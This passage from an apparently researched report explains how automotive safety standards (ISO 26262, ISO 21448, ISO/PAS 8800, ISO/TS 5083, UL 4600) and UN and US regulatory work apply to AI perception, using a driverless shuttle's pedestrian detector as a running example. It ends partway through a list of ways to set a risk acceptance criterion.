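| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions in any industry | Nothing compulsory |

The detector's developers need the first three. The shuttle's builder also needs ISO/TS 5083. UL 4600 is a worthwhile check on the result, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 is background reading. None of these documents is binding by itself, but contracts and regulators can make them binding.

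### ISO 26262 and the limits of code coverage

Work under ISO 26262 starts with a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (from S0, no injuries, to S3, where survival is uncertain), exposure (from E1, very rare situations, to E4, common ones) and controllability (from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control). The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's lookup table. If no rating is zero, adding the numbers in the three ratings gives the same result as the table: 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total means QM (quality management), which brings no ASIL requirements.

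One hazardous event for the shuttle is a failure to brake for a pedestrian. The collision could kill (S3), people cross in front of the shuttle on almost every trip (E4), and nobody on board can intervene (C3). The total is 10, so the event gets ASIL D. In a car with an attentive driver who could easily brake, controllability might be C1 and the result ASIL B. Removing the driver raises the level by two steps, even if the camera and the network stay the same. The developers might argue for a lower severity because the shuttle is slow. An assessor should examine that argument closely, since the developers would save money by avoiding ASIL D work.

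ASIL D determines how rigorously the team must guard against malfunctions. Among other things, the team has to estimate how often random hardware failures would violate a safety goal. This is useful because a memory fault could corrupt the detector's weights. But the scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, a draft for the standard's next edition, excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. A detector developed to ASIL D may therefore find no more pedestrians than one developed to ASIL B.

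Code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that tests have executed, illustrates the problem. ISO 26262 uses it to judge whether software testing was thorough. In a hand-written braking program, a branch that no test has reached may hide a fault. A neural network's program, however, performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image. Processing a single photograph of an empty street can execute nearly all of it, so a team testing a pedestrian detector could report almost complete coverage without having shown it a pedestrian. Whether the detector works well depends on its weights, which a coverage tool treats as data rather than code. Coverage is still worth measuring for the ordinary code around the network, such as the part that resizes images.

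A low integrity level can also be misleading. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, describe a level 2 car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. Its perception module mistakes a road beside the motorway for the motorway, so the car offers the feature where it is unsafe. This event scored S2, E2 and C2 in the hazard analysis, a total of 6, which corresponds to QM. A SOTIF assessment with the same severity and controllability found a risk that needed further work, because ISO 21448 requires it whenever both ratings are above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that every AI perception component rated QM needs a full SOTIF assessment. The shuttle's pedestrian detector is unlikely to miss out on one, but a less prominent network that judges whether the rain is too heavy for service might.

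### ISO 21448 and the scenarios nobody has listed

The introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the SOTIF standard, lists failures to perceive the environment correctly and poor robustness to changes in sensor input. It says these matter particularly for machine learning.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. An adult crossing in plain daylight is probably a known scenario that is not hazardous. If tests show that the detector stops detecting people when they step out of deep shade into low sun, the scenario is known and hazardous, and low sun is a triggering condition. The detector might also miss a person carrying a large mirror across the road, but if nobody has thought of or encountered this, the scenario is unknown and hazardous. The team tries to shrink both hazardous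 groups, and each requires a different kind of work.

For known scenarios, the team can modify the system or restrict the function, perhaps by suspending the service for an hour on winter mornings. The standard also covers handing control to a person, but a shuttle without a driver can at most stop and call a remote operator. The team then repeats the tests and estimates the remaining risk from the known scenarios.

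The team must search for unknown scenarios, for example by driving the real route for long periods without hand-picking scenes. No search can find every one, so the team estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all this work, and compares it with an acceptance criterion it had to specify earlier. ISO 21448 requires the criterion but lets the developer choose its value.

The standard does not cover faults or cybersecurity. An annex gives some guidance on machine learning, but the standard was not written as a method for specifying training data or explaining why a trained network fails. ISO/PAS 8800 fills much of that gap.

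### ISO/PAS 8800 and the AI safety lifecycle

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It applies to AI that performs a function and to AI that protects one, such as a network that checks whether the camera lens is dirty. It extends ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. Its scope is wider than ISO 21448's because it includes AI unrelated to observing the road, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

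The work follows an AI safety lifecycle. The team turns safety requirements from the vehicle's designers into requirements for the network. It then chooses a design, prepares data, trains and tests the network, analyses its errors and monitors it in use. The team returns to an earlier step whenever a later one reveals a weakness in it. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through one pass of the design and testing phases for a camera-based stop-sign detector, an example that adapts well to the shuttle.

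| Requirement | Hawkins's stop-sign detector | A possible version for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Missed objects | Correct detection in 95% of frames when a sign is within 80 m | A minimum detection rate for every pedestrian within stopping distance |
| False detections | No sign reported in more than 99% of frames where none exists | A limit on false braking, which can throw standing passengers to the floor |
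| Position | Within 1.2 m of the true position | Accurate enough to tell the kerb from the lane |
| Network performance | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 | Separate limits on recall and precision |
| Robustness | The same score in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and with hidden or damaged signs | The same limits in those conditions, and for varied clothing and posture |
| Data | Images that match the vehicle's camera and show UK signs | Images that match the shuttle's camera and show the people who use its route |

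The figures in the middle column come from an analysis of an imagined vehicle, and going from one figure to the next requires care. Mean average precision combines recall, precision and the accuracy of the boxes the detector draws around objects. To calculate it, testers vary the detector's confidence threshold, plot precision against recall and measure the area under the curve. They count a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough, and they average the areas across object classes if there are several.

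Suppose a detector never reports a false sign but misses one sign in ten at any threshold. The area is 1 × 0.90 = 0.90, so the detector meets the network requirement. But its recall is only 90%, below the 95% the vehicle needs. Hawkins points out that the team must justify its threshold against all three vehicle-level requirements, and in this case the justification would fail. Separate limits for the shuttle would make such a failure easier to spot.

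The 95% figure is also an average over frames, so on a literal reading a detector could satisfy it while missing the same one sign in 20 in every frame. At ten frames a second, the 99% figure for false detections would permit almost one false report every ten seconds, so the shuttle would keep stopping unless later software combined evidence from several frames. A per-frame requirement therefore only makes sense together with a description of what that software does.

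#### Properties, data and safety analysis

ISO/PAS 8800 also describes safety-related properties, which are general qualities that a team turns into measurable requirements. Abbaspour and colleagues do this for a module that checks whether a car is still inside its ODD. For robustness, the module must lose less than 1% in accuracy when satellite positioning is off by up to 5 metres. For fairness, its accuracy may differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural roads. Fairness for the pedestrian detector would more naturally concern differences between children and adults or between people with different skin tones.

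Each dataset has its own lifecycle, in which the team writes requirements for it, designs and collects it, checks it, and maintains it as the network and the roads change. The team must be able to trace each dataset requirement to an AI safety requirement, and must look for shortcomings in the data that could lead to a violation of an AI safety requirement. In Hawkins's example, the developers start with about 52,000 images from German roads for a vehicle intended for Britain, so they remove signs that do not exist in Britain. They also find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones.

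One of their remedies shows that a team can meet a data requirement without solving the problem behind it. The dataset had to contain an equal number of samples of each sign, but several wildlife warnings were rare, so the developers merged them into one class. This is harmless if the vehicle reacts to all wildlife warnings the same way. But if the shuttle's developers merged wheelchair users, people on crutches and people pushing bicycles into one class of "other pedestrians", they would make the dataset look balanced without adding any pictures of them.

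A safety analysis identifies why an error happens and what would prevent it. If the detector misses a child beside a parked van, the training set may contain too few half-hidden children, or the people who labeled it may have skipped them. The software that prepares images may have removed useful detail, or the confidence threshold may be too high. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the test score alone does not show which one is responsible. Familiar techniques for this analysis include fault trees, which trace a failure back to combinations of causes, and STPA, which identifies unsafe interactions between the parts of a system.

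#### Tests, argument and operation

ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass/fail criteria for every test of an AI component, and the team must test both the component and the system around it. The methods for choosing tests come partly from ISO 26262's software rules. They include testing boundary values and grouping equivalent inputs, though grouping is unreliable for images. Hawkins supplements these methods with artificially altered images. His selected model still met its required score up to a haze setting of 0.5 on the scale used to alter them.

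Under one of the document's most useful rules, a team whose network meets its requirements for only part of its intended range of inputs must report this to the designers of the wider system. The designers might add a sensor, or forbid the shuttle from running in fog beyond a certain density. They would first have to find out what fog density a haze setting of 0.5 corresponds to. The legal comparison with a careful human driver would depend on a separate measurement of how such a driver performs in the same fog.

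The team collects all this in an assurance argument, which becomes part of the vehicle's safety case. In the argument, the team has to explain why the requirements were right, why the data were adequate and why the tests support the claim. It can use both numbers and qualitative reasoning.

Once the vehicle is carrying passengers, the team still has to collect field data, evaluate new risks and periodically review the assurance argument. If a scooter hire scheme opens along the route, for example, the detector may have to detect many people who stand upright but move at 20 km/h. A retrained version would need new validation and approval before it went into service.

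#### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out

The document does not cover vehicle-level hazard and risk analysis. It starts from safety requirements that someone else has already allocated to the AI system, so a detector supplier that receives a poorly chosen requirement could follow every later step correctly and still deliver an unsafe product. The document also does not cover the development of AI outside the vehicle, such as a roadside camera that sends detections to the shuttle, although developers may use it as a reference where nothing better exists.

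According to ISO's summary, the document covers the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning but does not detail specific methods, such as deep neural networks. This omission is awkward because a modern pedestrian detector is almost certainly a deep neural network. The annexes partly fill this gap, with headings in an August 2024 ISO draft that include guidance on finding "software units" inside neural networks, a comparison with the gaps in ISO 26262, and typical performance metrics. Engineers therefore get a list of metrics and advice on designing thresholds, but no required level of recall and no rule for choosing one type of network over another.

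### The whole shuttle

Even if the detector meets its requirements, the shuttle can still be unsafe, for example because the planning software reacts too late. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), the technical specification ISO/TS 5083, covers the design, testing and operation of a complete level 3 or level 4 ADS. Its users define the ADS feature, choose risk acceptance criteria, derive safety requirements and build an ADS safety case. They also have to deal with matters outside a perception team's control, such as maintenance and instructions for ambulance crews. An annex applies the ideas of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, so it can help connect the detector's assurance argument to the shuttle's safety case.

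ISO/TS 5083 does not cover safety during development, although it calls this a key consideration. The gap matters because development vehicles can crash on public roads, as one did in Tempe in 2018. A shuttle company planning road tests needs separate rules for its test operators and cannot rely on a safety case for the finished product.

UL 4600, an American standard, approaches the same task through the safety case. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the standard also covers the parts of level 3 driving that do not involve the driver. The standard is goal-based, meaning developers must support their safety claims but may choose their own methods. It includes long lists of prompts on subjects to consider.

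UL 4600's prompts help teams remember things they might otherwise overlook. A team that has spent two years on its detector's recall in daylight may need a reminder about dirty lenses or maintenance staff. But the prompts' value depends on the quality of the answers. The shuttle team could write a paragraph on every item and still base its argument on poor test data, and UL 4600 sets no pass mark for the detector that would expose this. The standard works best when the people checking the answers did not write them.

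ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is less specific to cars. It distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The pedestrian detector belongs to the first group. If the shuttle also had a simple radar brake with no AI, the second group would describe how the brake protected people from the detector's mistakes. The technical report also classifies AI technologies by how well existing safety standards suit them. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I, but the trouble with code coverage suggests that the detector does not belong in that class.

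The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is to succeed the report. Its first part will contain requirements for use alongside functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The shuttle team has little reason to wait for the series, because ISO/PAS 8800 has already adapted many of the report's ideas to road vehicles. The series will matter more to a supplier that sells the same detector for factory trucks.

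### Working with editions that are about to change

All the ISO vehicle standards in this selection are under revision in December 2026. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, and ISO reviewed and confirmed its software part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), in 2024. On 14 October 2026, national standards bodies began a 12-week vote on drafts of the hardware part and the supporting-processes part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, so voting will end in early January. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that the new edition would be published in 2027, with updates on AI. The drafts exempt systems already under development when the new edition appears, so a team working on the shuttle now can finish under the 2018 text.

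The other revisions are at earlier stages. In October 2025, ISO decided to revise ISO 21448, and it began studying a working draft in July 2026. It marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision in December 2025, eight months after publishing it. In the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series on functional safety and AI systems, the comment period on a draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. UL 4600 remains in its third edition.

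ISO/PAS 8800 is changing the most. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and abandoned a plan to replace it with two further publicly available specifications. On 7 October, ISO instead registered two parts of a full International Standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology and application. Later parts are to cover machine learning in detail, so the text that the shuttle's engineers need most may be the last to arrive. ISO has been preparing a separate report since June 2026 on applying the 2024 document to automotive examples, and that report could help them sooner.

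The sensible course is to use the editions in force and record which one each requirement comes from. This record makes it much easier to work out later what a revision affects. Waiting for the new editions would take years, and most of the work on data and triggering conditions will be needed under any edition.

### Why the standards do not state how much evidence is enough

ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on principles for a project-specific assurance argument. According to its introduction, AI has too many applications with different safety requirements, and the state of the art changes too quickly, for the document to specify in detail what would make the remaining risk acceptably low.

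Applications vary so much that any single figure for required recall would be too strict for some vehicles or too lax for others. Suppose the shuttle takes half a second to react and then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, to protect standing passengers. It would need about 8 metres to stop from 20 km/h and about 39 metres from 50 km/h. A detector that is reliable up to 15 metres might therefore be good enough at 20 km/h but deadly at 50 km/h. The required recall also depends on whether a lidar can detect people the camera misses.

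The speed of technical change is a weaker reason for leaving out a number, because committees can revise it like anything else in a standard. Committees could also settle matters that vary less than recall does. For example, a future part on pedestrian detection could list the groups of people for whom developers must report separate results. ISO/PAS 8800 is not limited to any particular vehicle function, so it could hardly include such a list, but the planned series leaves room for application examples.

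When a standard leaves the numbers open, developers have to choose them, which is easy to get wrong. In a proof of concept by Abbaspour and colleagues, the module that checks the ODD must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It produces at least five confidence scores a second, or at least 180,000 in ten hours. If each score leads to a classification, 180,000 scores could include 1,800 errors under the first requirement but only one under the second. Developers would have to decide whether to count single outputs or whole episodes before they could test either requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues plan to tighten such requirements until the measured risk falls below a target for the whole vehicle, such as one undesired event per million kilometres.

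An assessor can use the standards to find gaps in the shuttle's file, such as a dataset that nobody analysed or a test without a pass mark. The standards help much less in deciding whether a pass mark of 95% should have been 99%. The right pass mark depends on how much risk the shuttle is allowed to pose and how much of that risk the detector is allowed to contribute.

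## How research findings enter standards and how standards gain legal weight

Before the shuttle's pedestrian detector could have a pass mark, researchers would need to show that some measurement predicts safety on the road, a committee would need to agree on how to take that measurement, and a regulator would need to give it legal force. A similar process has taken place for cars that cut in on motorways. For learned perception, committees are still working on how to take the measurements.

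### From project to committee to law

Research reaches ISO mainly through the experts whom national standards bodies nominate to its working groups. A publicly funded project can pay for these experts' time and supply them with a draft. Simon Burton, who wrote *Closing the gaps* with John McDermid, led the group behind ISO/PAS 8800. Siddartha Khastgir, the Warwick researcher who welcomed the UN rules, led the work on ISO 34503, which standardises how to describe an ODD. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) relied on this overlap between researchers and standards writers in their survey of the field, *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*. They could not obtain the unfinished standards, so they used publications connected to the working groups to anticipate the contents.

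Companies can also supply the first draft. In 2019, eleven firms, including BMW and Intel, published a white paper called *Safety First for Automated Driving*. In 2020 it became the basis of a technical report, ISO/TR 4804, which ISO/TS 5083 replaced in 2025.

The letters in these names show how settled a committee thinks its subject is. A technical report (TR) contains only information. A publicly available specification (PAS) contains requirements, but a simple majority of the committee's voting members can approve it. A PAS lasts three years and can be extended once for another three, after which ISO must convert it to another type of document or withdraw it. A technical specification (TS) needs a two-thirds majority and suits a subject that is still developing. ISO reviews it after three years. A full International Standard also goes to a vote of ISO's national members and has no expiry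 date.

ISO 21448 went through these stages quickly, becoming a PAS in 2019 and a full standard in 2022. ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024, so its first three years end in December 2027, which leaves little time to finish the successor that ISO registered in October 2026. Burton and McDermid recommend the PAS format to regulators because it is faster, and they want regulators to join the committees so that both sides agree on principles early. The faster process also means that fewer people have tried to find fault with the text.

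A regulator can make a standard part of the law by citing it in a regulation. If the regulation cites a dated edition, the law can become outdated along with that edition. If it cites whatever edition is current, the committee that writes the standard can change the law without a vote by governments. UN working parties have asked for guidance on this, and a late 2025 UN agenda lists references to "private standards" in UN Regulations as a subject for WP.29. Citations can also contain errors. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain listed drafting faults in the UN's automated driving texts in October 2026, including a reference to "ISO 9001 Automotive". No standard has that name, and the car industry's version of ISO 9001 is IATF 16949.

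A regulator can instead leave the standard out of the law and treat it as good practice. Burton and McDermid regard published safety standards as the lower bound of best practice when a court considers liability, so the standard still carries weight. After a crash, a manufacturer that had ignored ISO 21448 would have to explain why. A regulator can also write its own text based on the research, as the UN did for motorway cut-ins.

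### Motorway cut-ins, a completed case

PEGASUS, a German project with 17 partners and a budget of more than €30 million, ran from January 2016 to mid-2019. It developed a way to test a motorway ADS with selected scenarios, since driving enough kilometres to meet every danger by chance would take far too long. Japan's economy ministry started a similar project, SAKURA, in 2018. SAKURA researchers recorded motorway traffic to measure how closely and abruptly other cars cut in.

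WP.29 adopted UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h, in June 2020. An annex provides a simple model as guidance on which collisions a competent and careful driver could prevent. The model starts timing the driver's response when the centre of a car in the next lane has drifted more than 0.375 metres from the middle of that lane. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then builds up to 0.774 g (about 7.6 metres per second squared) over 0.6 seconds.

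If an automated car is doing 60 km/h and another car cuts in at a steady 40 km/h, the gap between them closes at 5.6 metres per second. It shrinks by 6.4 metres before the model driver brakes, 2.9 metres while the braking builds up and 0.7 metres more before the speeds match, a total of 10 metres. The system should avoid a collision if the gap was longer than that when timing began, because a good driver would have. It can't fairly be blamed for a collision if the gap was shorter. Repeating the calculation for other speeds and gaps gives a map with a line between the collisions a good driver would avoid and those they could not, and a tester can check which side each collision falls on.

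ISO 34502, a general framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, followed in November 2022. Japan led its development, and the framework applies the same idea of foreseeable and preventable collisions.

Some of these links are better supported than others. The regulation credits "research by Japan" for the 0.375 metres and the 0.4 seconds. It does not name SAKURA, but the project's purpose makes its involvement likely. The case for PEGASUS is weaker because, although it helped to establish the scenario method, the regulation attributes none of the model's numbers to German research. The law also came more than two years before the standard, contrary to the usual order in which a project leads to a standard and the standard leads to a law.

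Even then, the driver model only partly became law, because it is guidance. The binding clause on cut-ins uses a simpler formula. For the same two speeds, it requires the system to avoid the collision if more than about 0.8 seconds remain before impact when the other car is 30 centimetres over the line.

### Why perception has no such model yet

A cut-in takes only a few numbers to describe. Researchers could measure those numbers in traffic, measure human reactions in a simulator and compare the two, and the result applies to any car with decent brakes. A pedestrian detector's performance, by contrast, depends on clothing, posture, light, background and other factors, in combinations that nobody has reduced to a short list of parameters. Any result also applies only to the network tested. Ullrich and colleagues point out that even fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task) changes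 the weights and makes earlier proofs obsolete.

The cut-in model also assumes that the system has already detected and located the other car when timing starts, which is when that car drifts. ISO 34502 includes hazards that arise in perception, such as glare, which helps testers choose conditions, but it doesn't specify a detection rate that a trained network must reach.

Germany's KI Absicherung project has already studied how to assure a pedestrian detector, but the committee work on measurement is much newer. ISO started a technical report on 2 June 2026, which DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* lists as ISO/AWI TR 25026. A technical report contains no requirements, so the shuttle's engineers could choose other metrics even after it is published.

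### The UN working group on AI

The UN's attempt to deal with AI in vehicles began in March 2025, when the United Kingdom and Germany raised the issue at WP.29. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), they said that manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions, and that approval authorities and their technical services had no frame of reference for auditing how the AI was developed. They also said that general AI laws might not suit the sector. They proposed a working group to review the literature, write a guidance document on best practice, report back and consider what further work was needed. Canada, China, the EU, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States supported the proposal. The EU added that the outcome should not stop anyone from later drafting binding requirements.

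By April 2026 the group had catalogued 23 risks and listed each with standards and frameworks that might help manage it, such as ISO/PAS 8800. The carmakers' and suppliers' associations proposed a version with 14 risks. Britain proposed six more about the organisation rather than the network, such as developers checking their own work. The draft of 12 May, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, sorts the risks into six categories.

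| Category | Examples in the draft | How it might affect the shuttle's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Insufficient documentation and governance | Nobody can say which images trained the version now on the road |
| Specification | Improper definition of intended use | The requirements assume adults, but the route passes a school |
| Model and training | Black-box behaviour, lack of robustness | A slight change in the picture makes a person vanish, and no one can explain it |
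| Data management | Data poisoning (deliberate tampering), distribution shift (data that differ from the road) | All the training images date from summer |
| Verification and validation | Insufficient test coverage | The test set contains no wheelchair users |
| Operation | Concept drift (the right answer changes over time), limited failure detection | Hired scooters appear on the route |

An official could use this list to question a manufacturer, but not to judge whether the answers are good enough. The group has become less ambitious on that second point. It originally planned to produce guidance on best practice, but its revised terms of March 2026 call for a "reference document" with guiding questions and answers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group* (2026), the European Commission questioned whether this would still meet some countries' needs. Sweden accepted the new terms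 but said that someone would eventually have to clarify how authorities and technical services should assess AI, which is the gap that had led Britain and Germany to propose the group.

The group met in London on 3 and 4 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that at the meeting the group heard a presentation on ISO/PAS 8800 and limited the use cases in its own document to driving functions. The group had not finished its work, and WP.29 gave it another year. The formal document is now due at the June 2027 session, and the group must submit it by around March because papers must arrive 12 weeks beforehand.

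Part of the remaining work is a July proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, to move the risk-by-risk table of practices to an annex and discuss common themes in the main text. This would make the document easier to read but probably less useful to auditors, who need to match each risk to evidence. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists group sessions in Tokyo on 26 and 27 October, online on 24 and 25 November, and in Washington in January. The group has instructed contributors to avoid prescriptive guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The text will therefore probably refer officials to existing standards as good practice without giving them new grounds for refusing an approval.

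### Interpreting and amending the driving rules

The draft interpretation document is meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies consistently apply the main UN rules on automated driving, Regulation No. 185 and its global counterpart. It includes guidance on evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) traces its progress. In May some countries wanted to finish it early, while others feared that a new timetable would disrupt their national consultations. In September the working party sent a revised text to WP.29 for consideration in November and possible adoption in March 2027. Regulation No. 185 could enter into force at the end of January 2027, so the first applicants may have to work from a draft for some weeks.

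The interpretation document could be important to perception engineers. The regulation sets no threshold, so assessors will probably come to expect the kind of evidence that the document describes as suitable.

The next round of changes to the rules themselves is also under way. Experts met in Sydney from 6 to 9 October 2026 to sort candidate amendments and planned a first session on them in The Hague in December. Several proposals concern handing control back to a human. Others could affect how a manufacturer argues about perception:

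- The European Commission proposed leading safety indicators, which are early warnings such as near misses, and a recovery plan for failures that hit a whole fleet at once. A faulty network update would be one.
- Britain explored approving an ADS as a separate unit, so that a supplier could have it assessed once for several vehicle types. It noted that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A detector's performance also depends on where the car carries its cameras.
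- Japan proposed a way to deal with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. Experts would first identify the issues, then discuss whether such systems need special requirements, and only then draft amendments.

The Commission supported its indicators with research that had not gone through a standards committee. It tested them on SHRP2, a US dataset of ordinary driving that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These are good results, but they come from human drivers. Before any collision, an ADS that keeps a safe distance from cars but fails to detect a cyclist would look safe on both indicators.

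Scenario research is getting a more regular channel into the UN through a task force on exchanging scenario information, which will hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026.

### The American consortium

The legal problem is different in the United States, where manufacturers self-certify their vehicles. A federal standard must be objective enough for the government to repeat the manufacturer's test and get the same result. A requirement to present a convincing safety case would be hard to make objective in this way. A performance standard needs a defined test and a numerical threshold, and someone has to collect the data to support that threshold.

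NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a consortium called A2SCEND, in which experts are to gather data and speed up the first performance standards for automated vehicles. NHTSA hopes these standards will replace the patchwork of state rules. The consortium will run for three years with $5 million, in partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the engineering society that defined the levels of automation. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* gives the start date as 30 July 2026 and reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety warned that the consortium should not be a substitute for binding federal requirements.

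The warning is fair. The same SAE affiliate already runs the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), whose company members publish best practices that they hope will lead to formal standards. AVSC's *Who We Are* quotes a RAND report that describes the group as small enough to agree faster than standards bodies often do. Quick agreement among developers is useful for a first draft, but pedestrians take no part in it. The sum is also small compared with the budget of PEGASUS, which had several times as much money for motorway driving alone.

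Meanwhile, an exemption in the same announcement allows the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, with oversight that NHTSA can adapt as the technology changes.

### How well the 2024 survey has aged

Ullrich and colleagues, from two German universities, published the most complete attempt to examine research, standards and regulation together. They chose references through a targeted search and from their experience with safety-critical car systems, so the survey is not a systematic review. It covers the law up to 23 April 2024.

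One count found 102 standards in progress. About a quarter came from the international committee on AI, 17% from the one on intelligent transport systems and 10% from the one on software engineering. The total is a better measure of how busy the committees were than of how much the new standards would help, since it includes standards such as ISO 3888-2, a track test in which a driver swerves around an obstacle.

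The survey's comparison between committees is more informative. The AI committees had already published standards on data quality and the life cycle of AI systems. The automotive committees dealt with data mainly as test scenarios, and the survey found only two automotive projects whose titles focused more directly on data. Engineers were therefore advised to read the general AI standards alongside their own.

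The survey therefore argues for "data-driven" assurance. Conventional verification checks a system against written assumptions. In a trained network, many of the assumptions are implicit in the training data, and those about where it will operate are implicit in the test data, so engineers have to check the data. They should explore how the system behaves, observe whether the assumptions hold, and fix the system or narrow its use if any do not hold. After release, software can compare camera images with the training data and flag a mismatch.

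The argument is sound but limited. Ullrich and colleagues leave a precise definition to later research and concede that nobody has found a general way to turn such analysis into reliable statements about safety. They also see an advantage in safety engineers not needing to study a network's architecture. That is doubtful, because an engineer who cannot examine the network will have trouble finding out why the detector missed a person.

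Several of the survey's findings have since changed.

| Finding in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automotive standards neglect data and the AI life cycle | Largely overtaken within weeks by ISO/PAS 8800, which covers both |
| No standard combines data-based processes with functional safety | Partly overtaken: ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262 but leaves the pass marks open |
| No global approach to AI regulation is likely soon | Still true of AI; for automated driving, the UN now has a global technical regulation |
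| Regulators need to define acceptable risk | Still open: the UN benchmark is a careful driver, without a number |
| The AI Act's high-risk articles will probably affect automated vehicles | Mostly wrong as a statement about direct duties |

The last row was avoidable. Burton and McDermid had already noted this limit in January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal.

### Whether to regulate before the methods settle

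Burton and McDermid think standards will always lag behind the technology, because international consensus takes time and committees keep their scope narrow so that they can finish. In the meantime, they say, a regulator can restrict the vehicle's function until existing standards cover it, accept other measures that the manufacturer shows to be equivalent, or prohibit the system. The regulator should closely monitor whatever it permits. Pilot projects would test the rules along with the vehicles, and manufacturers might have to requalify their systems at intervals as standards improve.

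Their main reason is that some risks only appear in operation. If nobody can list every triggering condition in advance, a regulator that waits for a complete method is waiting for knowledge that can only come from vehicles on the road. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, gives similar advice. It recommends that authorities require companies to report incidents and disengagements, along with the distances driven and the conditions, so that the figures can be interpreted. It also recommends that authorities build up their own expertise, which is hard while most of the skilled people work for the companies. The report is itself an example of the lag, since it was published in 2025 but draws on a meeting held in January 2023.

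On the other side, Canada's representative urged UN experts in January 2026 to engage with industry and not to consider regulation mature enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the AAPC, which speaks for American carmakers, asked that the AI document use neutral language and not pre-empt regulatory requirements. Carmakers have an interest in fewer rules, but caution is also justified on other grounds. The ITF warns that manufacturers can tune their systems to known scenarios, so it wants authorities to vary and randomise the scenarios. A poor metric is also slow to remove from an international text, and the final drafts of the next UN amendments are not due until January 2029.

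End-to-end systems are perhaps the best argument for waiting. In 2023, Burton and McDermid excluded these systems from their proposals because they raised too many open questions. A year later, Ullrich and colleagues argued that modular end-to-end systems could perform better and so improve safety. Japan now wants the UN to consider end-to-end systems. If regulators had set a minimum recall for pedestrian detectors in 2023, they would now have to deal with cars that have no separate detector to test.

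But this is an argument against setting numbers for components too early, and much of what Burton and McDermid want does not depend on them. Reporting duties, audits of the manufacturer and limits on where a vehicle may drive will be useful whatever network the vehicle uses, and they produce data that researchers lack. Regulation No. 157 also suggests that regulators can set numbers early if the task is narrow enough. They began with lane keeping at up to 60 km/h and raised the limit to 130 km/h two years later. For perception, an authority might start in a similar way with a slow shuttle on a fixed route, setting a detection requirement for that route and speed and revising it as results come in.

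## Setting a risk target and dividing it down to the perception component

An authority setting a detection requirement for a slow shuttle, or a manufacturer proposing one, would have to start with an acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle and derive the requirement from it. The acceptance criterion is the level of remaining risk below which the vehicle counts as safe enough. ISO 21448 lets the developer choose the criterion, and the usual methods for choosing it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same vehicle is safe enough.

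### Ways to decide what is safe enough

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists four rationales that ISO 21448 offers, each of which needs different data.

- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) means reducing risk until further measures are no longer worth their cost. The developer has to study what else it could have done.
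- "At least as good overall", known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, compares the vehicle with established systems of the same kind.
- Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the death rate of the healthiest age group. Railway engineers traditionally put that at 2 in 10,000 a year and let one technical system add at most a twentieth of it, or 1 in 100,000.
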